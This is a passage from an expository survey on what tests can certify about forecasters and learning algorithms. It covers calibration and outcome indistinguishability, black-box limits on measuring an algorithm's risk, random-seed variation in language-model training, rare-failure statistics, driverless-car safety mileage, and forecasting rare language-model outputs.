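They prove that for any ε there is an expressible test that an informed forecaster fails with probability below ε, but that every forecasting program fails with probability above 1 − ε under some process. The proof uses the same technique as Fortnow and Vohra's first result. The manager lists all possible programs and, for each one, writes a weather record chosen to make that program fail. He fails a forecaster if one of these records occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below a set limit. The limit is ε/2 for the first record, ε/4 for the second, and so on. These limits add up to ε, so an informed forecaster fails with probability below ε.

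Some programs on the list will run forever without producing a forecast, and the manager has no general way to tell which, so he works on the records a little each day. If he finishes one late and finds that the forecaster should already have failed, he dismisses her then. The delay does no harm because the trial has no end date, and it lets him keep the test within polynomial time.

Hu and Shmaya also show that the fraud could manipulate any expressible test if he had a device that solved the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If the trial has a fixed length, the fraud doesn't need such a device. Given enough time, he can go through a finite list of strategies until he finds one that works. If the trial has no end date, his first forecast has to leave him a good continuation for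 10 days, for 1,000 days and for every longer period. A program that searches far enough can discover that a first forecast leads to a dead end, but it can't confirm by searching that a forecast doesn't.

A similar limit applies to calibration under many checking rules. A randomising forecaster can satisfy all the rules that a computer could carry out, but a computer may not be able to carry out his method. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) shows that no single forecasting program can satisfy all the efficiently computable rules that take both weather and forecasts into account, even if the program only has to give answers along the record that actually occurs.

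Like the factoring test, Hu and Shmaya's test is guaranteed to put a program at risk of failing only when the process is built to defeat that particular program.

### When nature is efficient as well

*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) borrows its definitions from interactive proofs. A test is complete if the true theory passes, and sound if an uninformed forecaster passes only with small probability. These resemble Pomatto's two demands, but here soundness may apply only to forecasters with limited computing power.

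Chung and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that if nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, then for every complete polynomial-time test there is a polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing and passes with high probability. Restricting nature can help a tester, as it does when days are independent, but this restriction also helps the ignorant forecaster, who now faces only processes that run quickly. Chung and colleagues also study other versions of completeness and soundness, and find that some of them allow good tests.

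If factoring is hard, the theorem cannot cover the process used in the factoring test, even though picking two primes and multiplying them is fast. The process is presumably fast only because it uses hidden primes chosen before the first day. Somebody who sees only the record cannot quickly compute the chances for the next day. The factoring test therefore catches efficient frauds when the process depends on hidden information that the expert also has. The atmosphere also has a state that the airport's instruments only partly reveal, so it isn't obvious whether the theorem or the factoring test is the better guide to weather.

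### True enough for which tester?

Testers have limited computing power too, so data may contradict a theory without anyone being able to notice. Gradwohl and Shmaya (2013), in *Tractable Falsifiability*, propose a stricter notion of falsifiability, under which every observation inconsistent with a theory must have a short proof of the inconsistency. They give examples of economic theories that are falsifiable in the usual sense but not in this one.

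Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a standard for predictions that depends on what the tester can compute. They consider a population of cases, such as patients or days, rather than one long record. Nature gives each case i a probability, and a predictor states its own probability p(i). The tester receives a case drawn at random, along with an outcome. This is either the real outcome, o*, or a simulated one, õ, which a computer drew with probability p(i). She looks at the pair and answers 1 or 0. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of testers if every tester A in the class satisfies

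|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In other words, she answers 1 almost equally often for real and for simulated outcomes.

The almanac clerk forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day at an airport where the true chance is 55 percent on half the days and 5 percent on the rest. A tester who can recognise the riskier days from the previous evening's pressure readings answers 1 if the day is one of these and it rained, and 0 otherwise. She answers 1 in 27.5 percent of cases with real outcomes, but in only 15 percent with outcomes simulated from the clerk's forecasts. This gap of 12.5 points shows her that his forecasts are wrong. But if sorting the days required factoring a huge number, no fast tester could find the gap or distinguish the clerk's forecasts from the true chances.

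A forecast then has to be only true enough for a particular tester. This also removes the condition that Sandroni's theorem depends on, which is that a manager who sets a pass mark must set it low enough for an expert on any conceivable weather to pass. A tester who compares real outcomes with simulated ones needs no pass mark, because the simulated outcomes only have to match the real ones. She can ask, for instance, how much more it rains on one group of days than on another, even though the answer varies from one nature to the next. The predictor cannot satisfy her by competing with an imaginary nature that would have done badly.

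#### Building such a predictor

Dwork and colleagues start from any predictor and look for a tester in the class who can tell its outcomes from real ones. They use her answers to find which predictions are too high or too low, and correct them. The tester who caught the clerk, for example, shows that his forecasts for the riskier days are too low, so he might raise them by 12.5 points, to 42.5 percent. Each correction reduces the average squared distance between the predictions and nature's probabilities by at least ε². If all the predictions start at 50 percent, this distance is at most 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 when ε is 0.05. This calculation ignores errors from estimating the gaps on limited data.

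The computation required depends on how much the tester may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival, and they consider four levels of access the board could have.

| Access | What the board sees | Size of a predictor that is sure to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patient files with real or simulated outcomes | about s/ε² |
| Sample | Also the prediction for each of these patients | about s/ε² |
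| Oracle | Also the prediction for any other patient it asks about | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | Also the program itself | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Here s is the size of the circuit that runs the board's test, q is the number of times the test may query the program, and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². When testers have access to the program's code, their size may also grow as a fixed power of the program's length.

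At the two lower levels, the standard is closely related to familiar ones. Without access, it amounts to getting the average right in every group of patients that a tester in the class can identify. With samples, it amounts to calibration within each of these groups, called *multicalibration*.

None of these sizes depends on how complicated nature is. Dwork and colleagues point out that this can be good, because one can learn a model that passes very powerful tests, or bad, because that model may still be wrong in ways that no efficient test will reveal.

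#### Why asking questions helps

Letting the board question the predictor makes its test much stronger. Dwork and colleagues show this with an example in which outcomes depend on counting cliques, which in a social network are groups of people who all know each other. One can count the cliques of four by going through the people one by one, counting the cliques of three among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results and dividing by four. If the board can ask the predictor about cliques of three, it can therefore check the predictions about cliques of four, then use those to check the predictions about cliques of five, and so on. This takes the board little computation, whereas counting large cliques from scratch takes far longer by any known method.

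If counting them is that hard, a predictor that satisfies these fast testers must be slow, in the sense that no single polynomial in the testers' running time and 1/ε can bound the predictor's running time. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those that courts use in the United States, should at least be able to query the program, not just see a list of its past predictions. The auditors must also be able to choose their queries after seeing the case. If they had to make all their queries in advance and keep only a short summary of the answers, they could do essentially nothing more than they could with samples.

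A tester with more cases can detect smaller differences, but the improvement is limited. Suppose testers have query access and some real data to practise on. If no tester of a given size can gain more than ε/m from one case, then none of that size can gain more than ε from m cases. In a trial of 100 cases, for example, a limit of 0.05 percentage points per case keeps the total gain to at most 5 points.

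#### Data, decisions and new information

Later research has made such predictors easier to learn. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method that works for any finite family of bounded tests and needs about as little data as possible. The finished predictor makes no random draws. The method also covers *omniprediction*, where people who face different losses from the same errors can all use one predictor. Each person does about as well as with the best rule in some comparison class. The people who use the forecasts can therefore help decide which tests matter. For example, a traveller deciding only whether to take an umbrella needs forecasts that pass the tests relevant to that decision.

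*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. According to the paper, training a model until its prediction error is close to the minimum makes its continuations, over a window of k tokens, look like the training text to every recurrent neural network below a certain size. Such a network is a program that reads a text one token at a time. Because the standard is similarity to the training text, a model trained on texts full of errors would have to reproduce the errors to meet it.

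Indistinguishability also depends on what the tester can observe about each case. If the airport installs a radar, testers may be able to pick out wet days that used to look like all the others, and forecasts that used to pass their tests may fail. Dwork and colleagues show that the forecaster can then start from his old predictor and resume correcting it with the new data. Each substantial correction brings his forecasts closer to nature's probabilities, so new instruments can lead to only a limited number of such corrections.

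## Can limited data show how well an algorithm learns?

An airport that buys a finished forecasting program needs to know only how good that program is, but a company that sells the learning algorithm to hundreds of airports needs to know how good the algorithm's programs will be on average. Luo and Barber show that a modest amount of data is usually too little to measure this average, though it can be enough to measure how good a single program is.

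### One model and the average model

As before, R(f) is the risk of a fitted model f on cases from a distribution P. The risk of the algorithm A that produced it is the average of R(f) over random training sets of n cases from P:

Rₙ(A) = E[R(f)].

If the algorithm also makes random choices during training, the average covers those too.

The airport can estimate the risk of its own model with a holdout set, a random sample of cases that the supplier did not use in training. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 holdout days, its true error rate is very probably between 8 and 12 percent, however the algorithm works. But suppose the algorithm returns a perfect model from half of all training sets and an always-wrong model from the other half. The algorithm's risk is then 50 percent, but a holdout test of any one model shows an error rate of 0 or 100 percent.

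Many researchers try to estimate how well an algorithm learns through *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat this for each part and average the ten results. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their cases, so the results provide less evidence about the algorithm than results from ten separate training sets would.

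### What the tester may do

In Luo and Barber's setup, the tester has N cases from P and the algorithm as a function in a software package. He may run it any finite number of times, on all or some of his cases or on cases he has made up, and he may use the results of earlier runs to plan later ones. He may also study the formula of every model the algorithm returns. The test is still a black-box test because he may not read the algorithm's code.

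At the end, the tester either certifies that the algorithm's risk at training size n is below some limit τ, or declines to. Luo and Barber require the chance of certifying an algorithm that misses the limit to be at most α, whatever the algorithm and whatever P. The *power* of the test is the chance of certifying an algorithm that meets the limit. Because this tester must rarely certify a bad algorithm, he has to turn away good ones, whereas Sandroni's tester had to let frauds through so that he would rarely turn away an expert.

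### Why a perfect learner fails

Suppose an algorithm always returns a perfect model. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, α is 5 percent, and the tester wants to certify an error rate below 50 percent. The tester has just enough data for one training set, so N = n.

One extra instruction could sabotage the algorithm. If the training data included a day with a particular air pressure, specified to a great many decimal places, the algorithm would return a model that is always wrong. Pressure can take infinitely many values and the tester uses finitely many records, so there is always some record he is almost certain not to use, even if he makes up some of his own. Suppose an airport has the same weather as before, except that this day occurs just often enough to be in half of all training sets. The sabotaged algorithm's risk there is about 50 percent, so the tester may certify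 it at most 5 percent of the time.

But half the time, the tester's n cases do not include the special day, and he sees exactly what he would have seen with the honest algorithm at the ordinary airport. So if he certifies the honest algorithm with probability p, he certifies the sabotaged one with probability at least about p/2. Since p/2 can be at most 5 percent, p can be at most 10 percent. Retraining doesn't help, because he doesn't know which record to include.

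With twice as much data, he misses the special day only a quarter of the time, and the limit on p rises to 20 percent. Luo and Barber's theorem gives the limit for any algorithm and any loss that has a fixed maximum. Apart from a small correction that vanishes as N grows, it is

power ≤ α · (1 + (τ − R)/(Rmax − τ))^(N/n),

where R is the algorithm's risk and Rmax is the highest risk that any model could have. For a perfect learner, R is 0 and Rmax is 1, which gives these limits:

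| Data available, in training sets (N/n) | Highest power to certify "error below 50%" | Highest power to certify "error below 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 14% |
| 20 | 100% | 41% |
| 28 | 100% | 96% |

The tester therefore needs about 28 training sets' worth of data to be nearly sure of certifying a perfect learner as "below 10 percent error", and at least 55 if the learner's true error rate is 5 percent. Tenfold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the data, so N/n is only 1.1. At that ratio, a tester who keeps his promise about false certificates has at most an 11 percent chance of certifying even a perfect learner as below 50 percent error.

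If the loss has no maximum, the power can never exceed α, however much data the tester has. With α at 5 percent, no test does better than ignoring the data and certifying 5 percent of algorithms at random. The squared error of a temperature forecast, for example, has no maximum. Suppose an algorithm returns a perfect model except after one training set in a million, when it returns a model that is always wrong by 10,000 degrees. Its average squared error is 100, the same as if its models were always wrong by 10 degrees, but the tester will almost certainly never see the bad model.

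### Why simple batches are nearly the best test

The tester can come close to these limits with a simple method. He splits his data into separate batches of n + 1 cases. In each batch, he trains the algorithm on the first n cases and tests the resulting model on the last one. The results are independent, and the probability of an error in each is exactly the algorithm's risk. With 29 batches, he can certify "below 10 percent error" if he sees no errors, because a perfect learner always passes this test and an algorithm with a 10 percent error rate passes only 4.7 percent of the time.

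A sabotaged algorithm's models are either entirely right or entirely wrong, so testing a model on one case reveals nearly everything about it. Testing it on more cases reveals nothing about the other models. Reusing the same data in new combinations doesn't help either, since a record missing from the data is missing from every combination.

To use this test to find out how well an algorithm learns from ten years of records, an airport would need 29 batches of ten years each, or about 290 years of records. If it had only ten years of records, each batch would cover about 125 days. The test would then measure how good the algorithm is after four months of data, and most algorithms do worse with less data.

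Comparing two algorithms is just as hard. If one's error rate is 5 percentage points lower than the other's, and a perfect model is possible, the tester needs at least 61 training sets' worth of data to be nearly sure of certifying the better one.

No reputable supplier would sell the sabotaged algorithm, so a sensible tester could reasonably ignore the possibility. This is consistent with the theorems, which limit only guarantees that hold for every algorithm. A tester who rules out hidden switches can learn far more from the same data, but the reason for ruling them out has to come from outside the test, such as from the code or a mathematical analysis of the method. Luo and Barber leave open whether some mild assumption would be enough.

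### Does stability help?

An algorithm is *stable* if removing one case from its training data hardly changes the model. Stability is an obvious assumption to try because it seems to exclude algorithms that a single record can ruin.

Luo and Barber measure an algorithm's instability by β, the average change in the loss on a new case when one of the n training cases is removed. They prove that if the algorithm makes no random choices, a fitted model's risk differs from the algorithm's risk by at most 2nβ on average. For example, if an airport trains a model on 3,650 days of data and β is 1 in 730,000, the average difference is at most 1 percentage point, so a holdout test of one model is also a good test of the algorithm.

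A weaker assumption doesn't help the tester. If he knows only that β is at most 2/n, here 1 in 1,825, the limit on his test's power is the same as before. The sabotaged algorithm easily meets this condition, because removing a given day changes its model only if that day was the special one and the training set contained no second copy. If half of all training sets contain the special day, this happens in about 1 in 10,500 training sets. The algorithm therefore counts as quite stable, although half of its models are perfect and half are useless. Stability solves the problem only when it is so strong that the fitted models hardly vary in quality.

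Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, found that the same obstacle limits tests of whether an algorithm is stable. They call an algorithm stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing one training case moves the prediction for a new case by no more than a set amount. When N = n, a test that is valid for every algorithm has a power of at most α/(1 − δ), which is 5.6 percent if α is 5 percent and δ is 10 percent. The tester can reach this limit by training the algorithm twice, once on all the data and once with one case missing, and further runs do not increase the power. Even knowing that the algorithm returns only very simple models, such as linear formulas, hardly helps, because the way it chooses among them can still be arbitrarily complicated.

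This result is most inconvenient for people who need to assume that an algorithm is stable. Some methods for putting margins of error around forecasts are valid only under that assumption. People who use these methods would like to train on all the available data, but when they do, the test is little better than chance.

Kim and Barber's argument depends on there being infinitely many possible records. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extended it to finite sets of records and testers with limited computing power. If a day's record consists of 40 yes-or-no readings and whether it rained, there are about a trillion possible sets of readings. A tester whose runs use a billion training cases in total can try at most a thousandth of them, which raises the limit on the power of his test by only about a thousandth of its value. With 20 readings, there are only about a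 million possibilities, and he could try them all. Short of such an exhaustive search, computing power cannot make up for missing data. A tester who can complete only one or two full training runs faces the same kind of limit, even if he has plenty of data.

Some algorithms are inherently stable. For example, an algorithm that forecasts from the most similar past days is stable because removing a day affects only the forecasts for days that resemble it. *Bagging*, which means training on many random samples of the data and averaging the models' predictions, can make other algorithms more stable. It may reduce accuracy somewhat if the samples are smaller than the full data set. Bagging also may not make β small enough for one holdout test to represent the algorithm.

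### Large AI models and their random seeds

Developers usually train a large AI model only once because each run is so expensive. They can test that model on as many new questions as they like, and so estimate its error rate on questions of that kind very precisely. That is enough for a customer who will use this model, but it doesn't show how accurate a model from another run of the same training procedure would be. When a developer trains one model with a new method and one without it, and reports that the method improves accuracy, the claim is based on only one run of each procedure.

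Some researchers have measured part of this variation by repeating a run with a different random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. The seed typically sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The data stay the same, so these experiments don't measure any variation that a new training set would add.

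van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, with two exceptions among the 50 runs. Both were at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training. The models agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.5. On questions with four options, all chosen equally often, this would mean giving the same answer about 5 times in 8. Two models with the same score can therefore fail on quite different questions.

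Results for larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy varied greatly on most benchmarks, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting values changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found little variation in three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters. Average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, and an extra first stage of training on artificial sequences added between 1.7 and 1.9 points in every run. The two results may differ partly because an average over many tasks varies less than a score on a single benchmark. On a grammar test, the effect of the same extra stage ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

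A few repeated runs can settle a comparison if the effect is large enough. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web text for training, with five runs of a 400-million-parameter model for each. Every score for one method was higher than every score for the other. If the method made no difference to the scores, this would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The result is good evidence about the two methods at that model size, though five runs could easily miss a failure that happens once in fifty runs. Cost again limited the testing, and the researchers repeated runs only for their smallest models.

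Seeds can also matter a great deal in *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to improve the training data before they repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they could not afford either.

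Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may go wrong in this way, but one bad run out of three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 1 and 90 percent. Still, the example partly answers the objection that algorithms with rare bad outcomes are contrived, because nobody sabotaged this one and nothing in the two good runs indicated that the other would fail.

Some behaviours vary more between seeds than others. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek, including the one with the low score. But *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models with three seeds, tested them for human-like errors of judgement, and found that some of these biases were nearly absent with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, varied slightly less. A developer therefore can't infer from stable accuracy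 that a behaviour is stable too.

Repeating large training runs is expensive, so developers look for cheaper evidence. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. They found that the benchmarks on which these models' scores differed a lot were mostly those on which a single model's score fluctuated towards the end of training. A developer can measure these fluctuations from a single run and use them to decide which small differences in score to ignore.

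Developers also compare training recipes on small models and assume that the better recipe will also be better for a large model. Heineman and colleagues tested this with 25 sets of training data. Small models best predicted the ranking of billion-parameter models on benchmarks where scores differed widely between data sets but fluctuated little within a training run. Both shortcuts rely on patterns that held in past experiments, and neither rules out an occasional bad run. For example, the end of a successful run cannot show that a run with another seed would have scored 8 points lower.

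## How much does a run of successful trials certify?

The precision of a holdout test on a single fitted model depends mainly on the number of cases. To keep the calculations simple, we assume that the system stays the same throughout the trial and doesn't adapt to it, which excludes the strategic forecasters. We also start by assuming that the tester draws cases independently from the same population the system will be used on.

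### A record without failures

The airport is considering a program that warns of ice on the runway, and the program gets 1,000 randomly chosen cases right in a row. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The manager can reject every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value he cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

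The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent after 1,000 successes with no failures, and about 3 percent after 100.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. A program that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure, so a clean record can't distinguish it from a program that never fails. As with the urn, the 95 percent describes the method, not this particular program.

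One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. To certify a rate below 0.3 percent while allowing for one failure, the manager needs about 1,600 cases instead of 1,000. He has to fix the number before he starts, because the guarantee no longer holds if he ignores earlier failures and counts only the cases since the last one. The guarantee also fails if a supplier tests several programs and submits only the best result. If he has 20 programs that each fail in 0.3 percent of cases, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will complete 1,000 cases without failing.

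The trials must also be independent. A thousand readings from one frosty night are closer to a single trial than to a thousand.

### Margins of error for average scores

Most tests produce an average score and not a clean record. If each case gets a score between 0 and 1, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the average of n independent scores is likely to be from the true mean:

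P(|average − true mean| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a margin of error of about 1.36/√n. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this is 4.3 percentage points. If a model answers 80 percent of them correctly, the tester can put its true accuracy between 75.7 and 84.3 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Researchers more often use the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. For an accuracy a, this gives a margin of 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n), or 2.5 points in the example. The margin is narrower because right-or-wrong scores vary less when most answers are right, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. But Hoeffding's inequality holds for every n because it doesn't rely on the bell curve approximation.

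Hoeffding's inequality and the bell-curve formula both work poorly when every trial succeeds. After 1,000 successes, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality puts the failure rate below 3.9 percent, a limit 13 times as high as the one from the direct calculation. The bell-curve formula gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean that 1,000 successes prove the system never fails.

#### Small language-model benchmarks

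In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller urged AI researchers to treat benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population and to report margins of error based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they found that it usually makes error bars much too narrow on smaller, specialised benchmarks, and they recommend other methods for fewer than a few hundred questions.

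On a benchmark of 30 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent will get every question right about a fifth of the time, and the formula then gives 100 percent with no margin of error. Across all possible scores, the formula's 95 percent interval contains the true accuracy only about 78 percent of the time. One alternative is a Bayesian calculation that, like Laplace's for the urn, treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand. After 20 right answers out of 20, it gives a 95 percent probability that the accuracy is above 87 percent.

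Questions that come in groups provide less evidence than their number suggests. For example, 1,000 questions might consist of ten about each of 100 texts. If a model's results on two questions about the same text have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 180 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 5.8 points. Reducing it substantially would take more texts, since adding questions about the same texts would hardly help. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about planning language-model evaluations that account for this grouping.

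### Failure rates too low to measure

For some systems, one failure in a million trials would be too many. Aircraft designers aim for a critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n formula, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

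Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such rates. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the versions vote. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours if their failures are independent. But different teams may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that they don't would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

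In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They show that a period without failures is weak evidence about a much longer one. If the tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight without one is 99 percent, but the chance of running another million hours without one is 0.1 percent.

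#### How many miles for a driverless car?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 2.996 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

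The 275-million-mile figure assumes the most favourable case, in which no one dies during the test. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would drive that far without a death only 5 percent of the time, and cars twice as safe would do so about 22 percent of the time. Even cars ten times as safe would have at least one death about one time in four. A developer who expects some deaths has to plan for much longer distances. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

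The distance needed to show that the cars are safer than human drivers depends heavily on how much safer they are. If their death rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate, they must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer. If it is 5 percent lower, they must drive 215 billion miles, and if it is half the human rate, the same formula gives 1.1 billion. Less serious events are easier to study because they happen more often. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

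How many years the testing would take depends on the size of the fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, questions the assumption of only 100 cars and calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But nobody puts 100,000 cars on the road just to test them. At that scale the public is already using the system, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

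#### The record in 2026

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock could cite only 1.3 million autonomous miles, driven by Google's test fleet. Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is very close to the distance in their most favourable case. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it considers the distance too short for a meaningful comparison.

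For less rare events, the evidence is much stronger. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and in 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 58, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain.

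In three cities, Waymo's cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 3/n formula shows how much each of these records establishes on its own:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
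| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles puts the upper limit on its crash rate below a third of the human rate. In Austin the limit is only just below the human rate, and in Atlanta it is above. Drivers with the average human crash rate would have about a 15 percent chance of a clean record over the Atlanta distance. In an earlier update, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles there and estimated that human drivers would have had 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, which gave them about a 30 percent chance of a clean record by luck.

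Outside researchers have found similar results with fewer miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, the crash rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. Because people don't report about half of all crashes, the researchers had to judge which of the crashes reported by the companies a human driver would also have reported. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, which no other company publishes.

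These records combine the miles driven by all of Waymo's software versions because, the company says, splitting the data by version would leave too little for each comparison. The combined figure fairly describes what the service has done so far. It is evidence about next month's software only if new versions are at least as safe as old ones, which Waymo checks by other means before each release.

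### Evidence from outside the trial

A tester who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer trials. Suppose the ice-warning program is either sound and fails once in 100,000 cases, or faulty and fails once in 100. If the manager thinks both are equally likely, he needs 294 successes in a row before the probability that the program is faulty drops below 5 percent. If a review of the code has convinced him that the program is 90 percent likely to be sound, he needs only 75.

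The objection is that the tester may have no good basis for these starting probabilities. In this example, he also assumes that there are only two kinds of program, so his calculation gives no probability to one that fails once in 1,000 cases, even though such a program would have a 93 percent chance of passing the shorter trial. Enough trials would eventually correct a poor starting estimate, unless it left out the true failure rate. But testers can never run enough trials on extremely reliable systems, so a tester who ends up confident must have been nearly as confident at the start. Littlewood and Strigini raise this difficulty and do not think design reviews or a good development process can supply that much confidence.

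Simulation can give useful evidence about deaths that driverless cars' road mileage can't yet provide. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The value of this evidence depends on how well the simulator predicts what the cars and the people around them would really do. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot projects to supplement road mileage, and expect some uncertainty to remain even after all of them.

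### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Testers of language models can sometimes learn more from each trial than whether the model passed. For any query, they can estimate the probability that the model produces a particular bad output, even if it didn't do so in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the model's behavior on up to a thousand times as many queries.

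The method relies on Jones and colleagues' assumption that the highest values, after a suitable rescaling, become rarer at a steady rate. Statisticians call this pattern a Gumbel tail. One such rescaling turns a probability p into a score s = −ln(−ln p). In the following invented example with 1,000 test queries, queries become ten times rarer with each step up in the score.

| Score above | Probability of the bad output above | Share of queries | Source |
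|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0000002% | 1 in 10 | test |
| −2 | 0.06% | 1 in 100 | test |
| −1 | 6.6% | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 0 | 37% | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 1 | 69% | 1 in 100,000 | forecast |

The bad output is extremely unlikely on nearly all the test queries, so the tester may well never see it. But if the pattern continues, a service that answers ten million queries will receive about 100 that each produce it more than two thirds of the time.

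To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues looked at how often a query gives certain revealing keywords a probability above some threshold. They made forecasts only for thresholds that fewer than 1 in m queries exceed, where m is the number of queries in the test. They report that the forecasts worked in all the settings they tried. They also tried assuming a log-normal distribution, in which very high values are rarer. This moderately underestimated the highest probabilities and so badly underestimated how often they occur, because a small error in the score can mean a large error in the frequency. In the invented example, a forecast one step too low in the score is wrong by a factor of ten in the frequency.

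The forecasts can go wrong if the pattern changes beyond the range of the test. For example, if the model behaves badly only when a query contains a certain rare phrase, tests without that phrase won't reveal the problem. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did, only more of them.

### When use differs from the test

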